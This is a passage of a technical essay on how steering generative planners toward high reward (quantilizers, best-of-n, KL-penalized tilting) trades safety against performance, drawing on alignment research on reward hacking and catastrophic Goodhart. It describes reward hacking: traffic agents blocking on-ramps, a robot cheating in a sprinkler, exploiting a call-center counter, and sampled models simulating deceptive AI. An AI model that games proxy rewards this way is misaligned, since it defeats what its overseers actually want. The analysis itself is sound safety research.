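Another commenter thought diffusion planners were far worse than Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves, at finding narrow sets of options with very high value. The commenter added that tree search optimizes so hard that it also runs into the errors of its world model. Cannell replied that tree search doesn't scale as well as planning done entirely by a neural network. If the commenter is right, developers who need extreme performance will have a reason to abandon samplers for search, even if samplers are safe.

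### Drawing more samples

Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, made a related argument that doesn't depend on guidance. He imagined building a quantilizer from a language model. An operator prompts the model with a statement that a good person wants to accomplish some task and that a description of their plan follows. The program draws 1/q answers and returns the best, which is roughly like picking from the top fraction q.

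A system that draws one sample is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution. Even this safety is uncertain, since the model may write as somebody who only thinks of themselves as good. If the operator asks for an extremely capable person instead, the answers should improve, but the model might write as a biologist whose valuable invention also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic.

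With many draws, the best answer may come from a biologist more capable than any alive, or from a real biologist having the best insight of their life. It may also come from a simulated AI system that is only pretending to be a good biologist. Jermyn warned both that powerful agents can do more harm and that improbable answers are more likely to come from something that isn't human. He concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generative model to the extent that it is more powerful.

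He also thought the method was inefficient. Each doubling of the number of samples adds one bit of selection, so 1,000 samples give about 10 bits, and a million samples, which take a thousand times as much compute, give only about 20. He expected developers to gain more by training larger models for longer.

A commenter replied that this was the wrong comparison. Quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that have no generative model, when the training data are safe and the task needs little filtering, but nobody expects them to be safer than the generative model alone. The commenter considered the purely statistical trade-off fairly unimportant and worried more that the training data might be unsafe. The trade-off might also be avoidable by training a second model on the filtered answers.

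A planner can become more dangerous as it samples more and still be safer than a search program that performs equally well. Jermyn's argument matters most for people who hope to keep the safety of ordinary human behavior while getting far better results than humans do. Another commenter noted that the quantilizer's guarantee also requires a limit on how much harm an action can do that its score doesn't reflect, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist.

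Marks suggested asking the model to simulate only a fairly good biologist, then retraining it on its own output so that "fairly good" gradually comes to mean something better. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden jump from simulating people to simulating a deceptive AI system, but he did not find it very comforting, because a series of small steps could still lead from an average human to a dangerous machine.

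A planner can also select strongly without drawing many samples. Ryan Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, observed that prompting a language model is already like quantilizing, with q equal to the probability that a human would write that prompt. That probability is usually tiny, so any guarantee is very weak. But a weak guarantee isn't evidence of harm. For example, a long prompt about a particular soup recipe is extremely improbable, and the continuation will probably be harmless text about soup.

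The concern is more serious when the improbable condition is an extraordinary result. One participant in a later discussion argued that sampling is then equivalent to optimization in theory, since one can sample from a model of plans and their rewards on the condition that the reward is enormous. Another questioned whether this applies to trained networks. The training loss hardly constrains what a network does under conditions that almost never occur in its data, so the result depends on how the network generalizes. It might produce nonsense, as the commenter cfoster0 expected, or a more capable system might produce a plan that works.

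### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that an unsteered sampler mostly resembles its data and that very strong guidance makes its output bizarre. They disagree about what happens in between:

1. How far can a given amount of steering move a planner from its base distribution? Jermyn expected any real gain in power to cost safety, while one of his commenters considered the statistical part of that cost minor.
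2. Is a small move a safe one? It may not be if the score favors a few disastrous plans, or if one rare failure is enough.
3. Do practical guidance methods restrain a planner as well as the formula says they should? Cannell's confidence in a well-chosen weight depends partly on this.
4. When guidance pushes plans away from the data, do they fail harmlessly, and is there a middle setting that works better than both weak and strong steering?
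5. What does a model do when an operator requests a result better than any in its data?
6. Is the learned model a good enough copy of trusted behavior to serve as a restraint, and does it remain one after training on its own plans?

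## How far exact conditioning and reward weighting can move a planner

Suppose a behavior model has learned trusted behavior perfectly, the steering method samples exactly from its target distribution, and each plan has its predicted outcome. No real planner meets these conditions, but they let us calculate part of what Jermyn and his commenter dispute, which is how much safety is lost for a given gain in performance. The answer depends heavily on the rule the planner uses to favor high scores. Two planners can have the same KL divergence from the base distribution even though one chooses a rare plan more than 20,000 times as often as the other.

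### What a KL penalty aims for

The letter q will stand for a quantilizer's fraction here, so let π(τ) be the probability that a steered planner gives to a plan. A common way to choose π is to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(τ) R(τ) − (1/β) KL(π‖p),

which is the expected return minus a penalty for moving away from the base distribution p. A larger reward strength β makes the penalty lighter. (Many papers use the letter β for the penalty weight, which is 1/β here.)

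*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof of which π is best. Writing out the KL divergence and combining the sums gives

J(π) = (1/β) Σ π(τ) ln( p(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / π(τ) ).

The products p(τ)exp(βR(τ)) do not add up to one, so divide each by their sum, Z, to get a proper distribution:

p_β(τ) = p(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / Z.

Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(π‖p_β).

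Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J has a single maximum, at π = p_β. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole trajectories.

This p_β is the reward-tilted distribution that Diffuser approximates. Training a policy with a KL penalty and guiding a diffusion model with a reward can therefore have the same target distribution, although training changes the network and guidance changes only how the program samples from it.

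The penalty KL(π‖p) is infinite if the planner ever chooses a plan that p rules out. If a planner chooses such a plan half the time and otherwise follows p, the reversed divergence, KL(p‖π), is only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under this reversed penalty, the best policy can put probability on outputs that the reference policy never produces. The paper adds that some popular methods for training language models may have used the reversed penalty by accident.

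### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule starts with a prior distribution, weights each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, and divides by the total. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), writing about language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that tilting has the same form, with p as the prior, exp(βR) as the evidence and p_β as the posterior. Training a model for reward alone would, at the optimum, put all the probability on the single highest-scoring text. With the KL penalty, the optimum is instead a Bayesian update of the distribution the model started with.

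If there is a highest possible score, R_max, tilting can be done by drawing plans from p and accepting each one with probability exp(β(R(τ) − R_max)). The accepted plans follow p_β exactly, so tilting amounts to conditioning on acceptance. A plan with the top score is always accepted, and at β = 1 a plan that scores one point lower is accepted 37% of the time. Raising β makes acceptance less likely for every plan below the top score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly treats the strength of the penalty as setting the size of the update, which is modest when the penalty is strong. If scores have no upper limit, this method fails because some acceptance probabilities would have to be greater than one.

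Evidence can also be a simple yes or no. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. Texts with a curse word get a weight of zero, all other texts get a weight of one, and the texts that remain keep their relative probabilities. A driving planner could likewise reject every plan that runs a red light. If only one plan in 1,000 does so, rejecting it raises the probability of every other plan by only about 0.1%. Accepting only rare good plans can move the planner much further.

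Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a target distribution and sampling from it, and an engineer can get either one wrong. Practical guidance often fails to sample from its target distribution, but the results here concern the target itself.

They also acknowledged that their account did not yet explain why expected reward had grown roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in experiments with language models. Tilting produces exactly this pattern if scores under the base distribution follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of σ, tilting raises the average score by βσ² and produces a KL divergence of β²σ²/2 nats, so the gain is σ√(2·KL). At 2 nats, the average score rises by two standard deviations, which puts it above the scores of about 98% of ordinary plans.

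### Three ways to ask for high reward

Marks's *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* lists three rules that an operator could use to ask a model for high reward:

- Condition on a fixed return that the operator would be happy with, such as 100.
- Condition on a percentile of the returns seen so far, such as the top 5%.
- Weight each plan by the exponential of its reward.

Marks compared a fixed return to satisficing (settling for a good enough result) and the percentile rule to quantilizing. Exponential weighting seemed to him much more like optimization.

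Conditioning on an event removes all the plans in which the event doesn't happen and divides the probability of each remaining plan by the probability of the event. Each remaining plan becomes 20 times as likely if the event happens in 5% of ordinary plans, and a million times as likely if it happens in one in a million.

Asking for a fixed return is therefore a mild request only if people often achieve it. If one recorded plan in 20 scores 100, asking for 100 multiplies no plan's probability by more than 20. The same request is extreme where hardly anyone scores 100. Asking for exactly 100, rather than at least 100, still excludes a reward hack that scores 10,000.

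The percentile rule has the same strength in every domain, because the top 5% of plans has a probability of 5% whether the best plan scores slightly higher than the others or a thousand times higher.

With exponential weighting, the operator cannot tell from β alone how strong the request is, because that also depends on the scores. Marks described how a decision transformer could implement this weighting. The program first draws a return r with probability proportional to P(r)exp(r), where P(r) is how common that return was in the recordings, and then conditions the model on r. If one possible return is high enough, the program will draw it almost every time, even if almost no recorded plan achieved it.

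### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out the theory behind the percentile rule several years before decision transformers existed. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her result. A quantilizer ranks plans by score and selects from the top fraction q of the base distribution p. It gives each plan τ in that fraction a probability of p(τ)/q and every plan below it a probability of zero. A plan on the boundary gets the remaining probability. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

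Taylor's cost bound follows in one step. Let c(τ) be any harm that the score leaves out, with c never negative. Since the quantilizer gives each plan a probability of at most p(τ)/q, multiplying by c(τ) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under p.

For example, if ordinary calls at a call center do $2 of unmeasured harm on average, a planner that samples from the top 10% does at most $20 per call on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which plans cause it, but it is useful only if the average harm under p is small. A one-in-a-million plan that does $10 billion of harm adds $10,000 to the average harm of an ordinary plan, and up to $1 million to the average harm of a plan from the top 1%.

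A quantilizer also gets the highest expected score of any planner that keeps to the same limit, because it makes the best plans as likely as the limit allows before it uses any others. Without the limit, the guarantee fails. If a planner makes one plan 1,000 times as likely, and that plan is the source of all the hidden harm, the harm also rises by a factor of 1,000. Someone who knows only the average harm of ordinary behavior cannot rule this out.

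MIRI stated that the results depend entirely on the base distribution, p. Its announcement gives the example of a system that could lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease. A quantilizer will rarely choose this if it is very unlikely under p. It will also rarely hand its task to a maximizer if that is very unlikely under p, but Erdil disputed this premise, saying that a human programmer might well build one. The method also works badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. In emergency surgery, for instance, large benefits normally outweigh large risks. The cost bound would let the risks grow tenfold without guaranteeing that the benefits would grow with them.

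Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is a problem for planners that act in steps. If a planner makes two independent choices, each from the top eighth of the options, a particular pair can become 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it chose both together from the top eighth of all pairs, the factor would be at most eight. Over 20 steps, even choosing from the top half each time can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely. Diffuser replans after each action, so a version that quantilized at every step would face this problem.

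When the world is predictable, replanning with exact tilting adds no further optimization pressure. After the first few actions, the tilted distribution over whole plans already gives the correct tilted distribution over the remaining actions.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n can return a plan τ only if τ is among the n draws. Each draw produces τ with probability p(τ), so the chance that it appears is at most n·p(τ). Best-of-n can therefore raise a plan's probability by at most a factor of n.

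*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given plan τ when no two outputs have the same score. It is Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than the plan and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. For the top-scoring plan this equals 1 − (1 − p(τ))ⁿ, which is very close to n·p(τ) if the plan is rare, so best-of-n nearly reaches the limit for the plans that matter most here.

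The best of 100 draws has the same limit as a top-1% quantilizer. It is a little less selective, since about 37% of the time none of the 100 draws is in the top 1%.

Most of the benefit of sampling more plans comes from the first few draws. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n draws beats a fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 90% for nine draws and 99% for 99. Going from nine draws to 99 raises the win rate by about nine points but makes the rarest high-scoring plans 11 times as likely. The extra draws may be worth it if an operator needs a small chance of beating ordinary behavior by a very large margin, but they probably aren't for routine work.

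They also showed that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had given as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however many draws the program makes. The formula is accurate when the same output rarely comes up twice, as one would expect with long plans.

### Tilting with and without a top score

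Tilting multiplies a plan's probability by exp(βR(τ))/Z. If every score is between 0 and 1, exp(βR) is between 1 and exp(β) for every plan, so Z is at least 1 and tilting can multiply a plan's probability by at most exp(β). This limit is about 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 5 and 22,000 at β = 10. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) includes likelihood-ratio bounds of this kind for tilting.

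A plan's return is the sum of its rewards over all steps, though, so small rewards per step can still add up to a large return. If a plan has 100 steps that each earn up to 1, its return can reach 100, and at β = 1 the limit on the factor is exp(100), which is no limit in practice. If rewards have no upper bound, neither does the factor, and any plan with nonzero probability under p can end up with almost all of the probability.

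For example, suppose that ordinary plans score 0 and one plan with a probability of one in a million scores 20. At β = 1, tilting multiplies the rare plan's weight by exp(20), or about 485 million, which raises it to about 485. The ordinary plans together have a weight of about 1, so the planner chooses the rare plan about 99.8% of the time. A top-1% quantilizer would choose it once in 10,000 times. Best-of-n would need more than 6 million draws to choose it as often as tilting does.

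The outcome is very sensitive to β. The planner chooses the rare plan about 2% of the time at β = 0.5, half the time at β = 0.69 and 90% of the time at β = 0.8. An engineer who tests at 0.5 and then doubles β would get a planner that almost always chooses the rare plan.

Quantilizers and best-of-n use only the ranking of plans, so they would treat the rare plan the same way whether it scored 1 or a million. Tilting also uses the size of the score. This helps if the score is right, because a plan that is really 20 points better may be worth a great deal. But if the 20 is an error in the evaluator, that single error makes the planner choose the plan routinely.

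*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) describes a way to test safety-critical systems by tilting a diffusion model toward rare failures. It shows that tilting makes failures more likely exactly when the average of exp(βS) is higher among failures than among other samples, where S is the score that guides the search. The same condition determines whether steering toward reward makes harm more likely. If harmful plans mostly score badly, steering tends to make harm rarer. But a few harmful plans with very high scores can outweigh many with low ones, because an average of exponentials depends mainly on its largest terms.

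### Whether the best distribution collapses

At β = 1, the planner in the example did almost the same thing every time. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is normal for KL-regularized training. They compare two outputs, τ₁ and τ₂, under the best policy:

p_β(τ₁)/p_β(τ₂) = (p(τ₁)/p(τ₂)) × exp(β(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))).

They describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to β = 1,000. If two outputs are equally likely under the base distribution and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes exp(100) times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. The penalty then has little effect on the choice between them.

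They also simulated two high-reward outputs. One had a reward of 0.75 and a base probability of about 1.7%, and the other had a reward of 1 and a base probability of about 0.26%. The formula predicts that the best policy switches from the first output to the second at β = 7.6. In the simulation, it switched between β = 6.7 and β = 10.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that the best policy gives some probability to every action the reference policy allows, and concludes that collapse is impossible. Both results are correct, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ satisfies the proof and will never matter in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the expected-return objective itself. The penalty only opposes this pressure, and engineers have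 to tune it carefully.

If two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, and their relative probabilities stay the same at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a related case by training a language model to answer either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which was more likely to begin with. Under their formula, the best policy would have kept the original balance between the two answers, so it would never have come to prefer 2. At least part of the collapse must therefore have come from the training process.

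They see it as a flaw that training never favors a rare answer over a common one with the same reward. For a planner, this provides much of the protection. If an ordinary plan and a bizarre one both close the call, the planner still prefers the ordinary one by the same margin as before.

Their remedy raises the rewards of rare high-scoring outputs just enough to offset their rarity, so that every output above a chosen threshold becomes equally likely. In their tests, this produced more varied creative writing and more distinct high-scoring molecules in drug discovery. A planner trained this way would choose a reward hack that was one in a million before training as often as the most ordinary good plan, as long as both scored above the threshold. This diversity is useful when someone checks each molecule before use, but risky when a planner carries out its plans without such a check.

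### What a limit on KL allows

Some engineers set a limit on KL divergence and stop steering when the planner reaches it. If the limit is 2 nats, how likely can a one-in-a-million event become?

The calculation uses a rule called data processing, which Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, states as follows: applying the same observation to two random objects cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Here the observation is whether the event happened. If its probability rises from p to s, the divergence over whole plans must be at least

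s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

With p at one in a million, this reaches 2 nats when s is about 18%. A planner can reach that value by choosing the event 18% of the time and otherwise behaving normally. Tilting produces this behavior in the example with the score of 20 when β is about 0.61.

A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of plans has a divergence of ln(1/q) from the base distribution if no plan straddles the cutoff, so 2 nats corresponds to sampling from the top 13.5%. It can then raise any plan's probability by at most a factor of 7.4, so an event with a base probability of one in a million can happen at most about 7 times in a million.

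The table compares planners with a divergence of about 2 nats. The average gains assume that scores follow a bell curve. The last column shows how often each planner's plans fall in the original top one-millionth of scores.

| Steering | Average gain in score | Chance of a top one-in-a-million plan |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top 13.5% | 1.6 standard deviations | 7 in a million |
| Best of 19 | 1.8 standard deviations | 19 in a million |
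| Tilting | 2.0 standard deviations | about 3,000 in a million |

Here the quantilizer gains a fifth less than tilting and chooses the most extreme plans about 400 times less often. This supports the commenter who thought the statistical trade-off could be minor, at least for modest improvements. Jermyn's concern applies more to large ones. To gain four standard deviations, a quantilizer would have to sample from roughly the top 1 in 12,000 plans, and its limit would then offer little protection. If the scores have a few extreme outliers instead of following a bell curve, tilting can reach the 18% that the KL limit allows.

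Making the event rarer does not help much. At 2 nats, a one-in-a-billion event can still reach a probability of about 11%, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the event's rarity. A tighter limit on the divergence helps more, but even 0.1 nats allows a one-in-a-million event to happen about 1.2% of the time. Lu uses Pinsker's inequality to turn a KL divergence into a limit on how much any event's probability can change. At 2 nats that limit is 1, which offers no protection because no probability can change by more than 1.

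A KL limit restricts common events much more tightly than rare ones, which may be why it seems reassuring. If an outcome happens in half of all ordinary plans, a planner with a divergence of 0.1 nats can raise its probability to about 72% at most. Tests on a few hundred plans mostly measure common outcomes like this and will usually miss a rare outcome's rise from one in a million to one in 1,000.

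Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a measure that falls between a limit on KL and a limit on every plan's probability. It is the ratio π(τ)/p(τ), averaged over the plans that the steered planner chooses. For the top-13.5% quantilizer, this average is 7.4. Any planner with the same average can raise a one-in-a-million event to at most about 0.25%, much less than the 18% possible under the KL limit but far more than the 7 in a million possible under the limit on every plan. They built a sampling method around a closely related penalty. On grade-school math problems, its accuracy held up as the number of samples grew, while the accuracy of best-of-n eventually fell.

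An engineer who wants to keep tilting can cap the scores first. In the example with the score of 20, capping every score at 1 reduces the rare plan's probability at β = 1 from 99.8% to less than 3 in a million. But the planner can then no longer distinguish a plan slightly better than usual from one 20 times better.

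## How a small statistical shift can still give a bad result

A limit on KL divergence restricts how often a planner can choose a rare plan. Whether choosing it does any good depends on whether the plan deserves its score. Suppose that sampling is still exact and only the reward is wrong. The proxy reward U of a plan is then

U = V + X,

where V is the plan's true value and X is the error in its score. In a call center that counts closed calls, V is how much a call helps the customer, and X is anything else that affects the count. The planner can use only U.

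### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The damage depends largely on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. If errors follow a bell curve, an error more than ten standard deviations above the mean has a probability below 1 in 10²³. Distributions like this are light-tailed: the probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as some exponential. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability falls more slowly than every exponential. Formally, exp(at)·P(X > t) grows without limit for every positive a. Financial returns are an example, since one crash can outweigh months of ordinary trading.

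If two independent bell-curve quantities with the same spread add up to a very large number, both are probably fairly large. If they are heavy-tailed, one is probably enormous and the other ordinary. The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, so when only the error is heavy-tailed, an extremely high score mostly reflects an extreme error.

### Large rewards at almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

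The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high threshold t, raising the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold the same. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, because a fraction c/t of the plans now score above t. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

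For example, suppose the error X satisfies P(X > t) = 1/t² for every t above 1. An error above 10,000 then has a probability of 1 in 100 million. If a planner raises this to 0.1% and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The divergence is 0.001 × ln(100,000) + 0.999 × ln(0.999), or about 0.01 nats. If the proxy reward followed a bell curve, the same divergence could raise its average by at most about 0.145 standard deviations. Larger errors can produce the same gain with even less divergence. Raising the probability of an error above one million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats.

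At the call center, a rare sequence of keystrokes might make the phone system log one call as 10,000. A planner that uses it on one call in 1,000 appears to close about eleven times as many calls as before, even though the other 999 are ordinary.

Exact reward tilting is undefined in this case because the sum Z that normalizes the tilted distribution is infinite at any positive β. Every policy can be improved by going further into the tail, so none is best. A real planner has a finite number of possible plans, which makes Z finite, but a few plans with huge errors can still dominate the sum.

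None of this extra reward has to come from the true value, V. If V is light-tailed, a very small divergence can change its average only slightly. The reward then rises without limit while V stays about the same, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

Light-tailed errors are much less of a problem if they are also independent of V. The tilting factor is then exp(βU) = exp(βV) × exp(βX), so tilting toward the flawed score changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting toward V itself would. The error's only effect is that some of the divergence goes to raising X instead of V, and that share is half if V and X are bell curves with the same spread. Kwa and colleagues show that with such errors, a weaker penalty can raise the average of V without limit, provided that V has no upper limit and the tails are thin enough for tilting to be defined at every β.

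### Conditioning on a high score

A planner can also condition on a score above some threshold, with no KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved parallel results for this case, and these matter more for sampling planners. A KL-penalized training run could end at many different policies, and they think catastrophic Goodhart is only one possible outcome. With exact conditioning, however, the base distribution and the threshold completely determine the result.

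Suppose that X is independent of V, that its tail meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy, and that this tail is sufficiently heavier than V's. Then, as the threshold rises, the average true value of the plans above it returns to the average for ordinary plans. If the tail of X instead falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the plans above the threshold rises without limit.

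The average true value of high-scoring plans can start falling back toward the overall average even under mild selection. Let V follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let X have the same 1/t² tail as before. About 17% of plans score at least 3, and their average true value is about 0.8. About 1% score at least 10, with an average true value of 0.2. One in 10,000 scores at least 100, with an average true value of 0.02. If X followed the same bell curve as V, plans that scored at least 10 would have an average true value of about 5.

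A quantilizer conditions on a top fraction of scores, so these numbers apply to it directly. In this example, narrowing that fraction from the top 17% to the top 0.01% makes the planner less safe, because it raises the limit on any plan's probability from 6 times the base probability to 10,000 times. It also removes nearly all of the benefit.

### Evidence from two reward models

Measuring the errors directly would require knowing the true value, so Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two reward models. A reward model learns from people's preferences to score a language model's answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to get higher scores.

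One experiment used two reward models to score 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave the random strings scores that roughly followed a bell curve. The scores from the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, also roughly followed a bell curve for the generated texts, but were ambiguous for the random strings.

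Sampling rarely finds extremes, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored about 2.6 points above the average text, but its probability under Llama was around exp(−1340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward, which is close to the opposite of the keystroke example. This is decent evidence that these two models are light-tailed, although no search can cover more than a tiny part of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ or more possible strings, and the result has little bearing on evaluators for robots or cars.

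The assumption that errors are independent of true value is the less secure of the two. In 2023 Leo Gao, who had argued against Cannell's planner, and two colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of the true reward and optimized language models against smaller reward models. The large model's score first rose and then fell as the language models moved away from their starting point. Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce this fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value were related, perhaps because text that exploits a reward model also tends to be bad text. They add that Gao's reward models may have had heavy tails.

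They also show that assumptions weaker than independence may not be enough. Suppose V follows a bell curve, and the score is exactly right except for plans with V between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every value of V. But nearly all the highest scores belong to these middling plans with large errors, so the average true value of the plans above the threshold stays low however high the threshold is set.

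### When useless becomes harmful

These theorems imply that strong steering can be useless, but not that it causes a disaster. For example, the call center with the keystroke trick still serves its customers as well as it did before. To conclude that strong steering does harm, we need another assumption about what high-error plans do.

The plans with huge errors may themselves be very bad. If the keystrokes also shut down an emergency line, using them on one call in 1,000 could do serious damage at a divergence of 0.01 nats. The argument that V barely changes holds only if V is also light-tailed on the downside, which may not be true when rare catastrophes are possible.

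Kwa and colleagues suggest another possibility, that X and V trade off against each other. They cite Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's argument that when resources are limited, increasing what a proxy measures takes resources away from what it leaves out. They also describe a policy with a fixed KL budget that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it cheats, and how badly. Once the reward from cheating is large, lowering quality reduces the policy's reward much less than cheating less often would. The policy therefore loses any improvement in quality, though in this model quality falls only to about the base policy's level.

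Cannell claims that strange plans fail harmlessly, which amounts to denying both possibilities. The claim may well be right for many errors, such as a glitch in the scoring software. It seems less plausible when a plan scores highly by taking something people need.

### Small changes in actions, large changes in outcomes

Besides choosing a few rare plans, a planner can get a bad result by making many small changes, none of which looks unusual. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that doses insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy gives priority to reducing the cost of insulin. Training on the proxy with a penalty on changes in actions produced a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, yet the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy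 range.

Suppose that each dose normally varies independently around an average, and a planner lowers that average by a tenth of a standard deviation. The divergence is only 0.005 nats per dose, but it adds up to 5 nats over 1,000 doses. By then the total dose has fallen by 100 standard deviations of a single dose, while chance alone would typically move it by about 32. A limit on the divergence of whole plans would catch this shift, but a limit on the average divergence per action would not. A planner that generates short stretches of action, as Physical Intelligence's robots do, could drift in the same way even if each stretch stays close to the recordings.

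Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. They define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but ending up with less true reward than the base policy gets. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition.

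Their main theorem gives a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let G_U and G_V be the gains in proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations. Then

G_V ≥ (1/r) × ( G_U − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It equals the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over what the new policy does, minus one. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation, but a proxy gain of half a standard deviation guarantees no true gain. They also proved that almost no penalty based only on action distributions can give a general guarantee of this kind.

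They tested the idea on tasks in which training on the proxy alone leads to reward hacking. In the traffic task, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. Self-driving cars trained on the proxy learned to block highway on-ramps so that highway traffic moved faster. In the pandemic task, the proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause. The tomato task resembles the experiment Marks proposed, except that the robot cheats by standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

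| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, most of the improvement came from penalizing occupancy rather than from the choice of divergence, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato task, where the KL version reached only 6.86. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at its best penalty weight, and finding that weight requires the true reward. Occupancy is also harder to penalize, because the researchers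 had to train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and keep updating it as the new policy changed.

### Penalizing rare plans more heavily

The KL penalty is still used, though often with the very small weight that GX-Chen and colleagues described as common in 2025. DAPO, a 2025 method for training language models to reason, omits the penalty. Researchers who want to replace it mostly favor penalties that grow faster when a planner chooses something that is rare under the base distribution.

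Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to this kind of shift. In the example where a planner raises a 1-in-100-million event to 0.1%, the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. If the chi-squared divergence is limited to 1, the planner can choose errors above 10,000 only about once in 10,000 plans, and errors above one million only about once in a million. Because larger errors must be proportionally rarer, going further into the tail no longer raises the average error.

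Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why this is a suitable measure for a learned reward. Suppose that a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on samples from the base distribution p. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then limits its average error on the samples of a steered policy:

average error ≤ ε × √(1 + χ²).

The chi-squared divergence therefore indicates how far engineers can trust the reward model away from its training data. KL divergence gives no comparable limit. But the inequality requires a finite ε, and ε is infinite with a 1/t² tail.

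The two penalties also allow very different increases in a plan's probability. For scores between 0 and 1, tilting can multiply any plan's probability by at most exp(β). Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to around 1 + β, up to a constant factor. At β = 10, the limit drops from about 22,000 to roughly 11.

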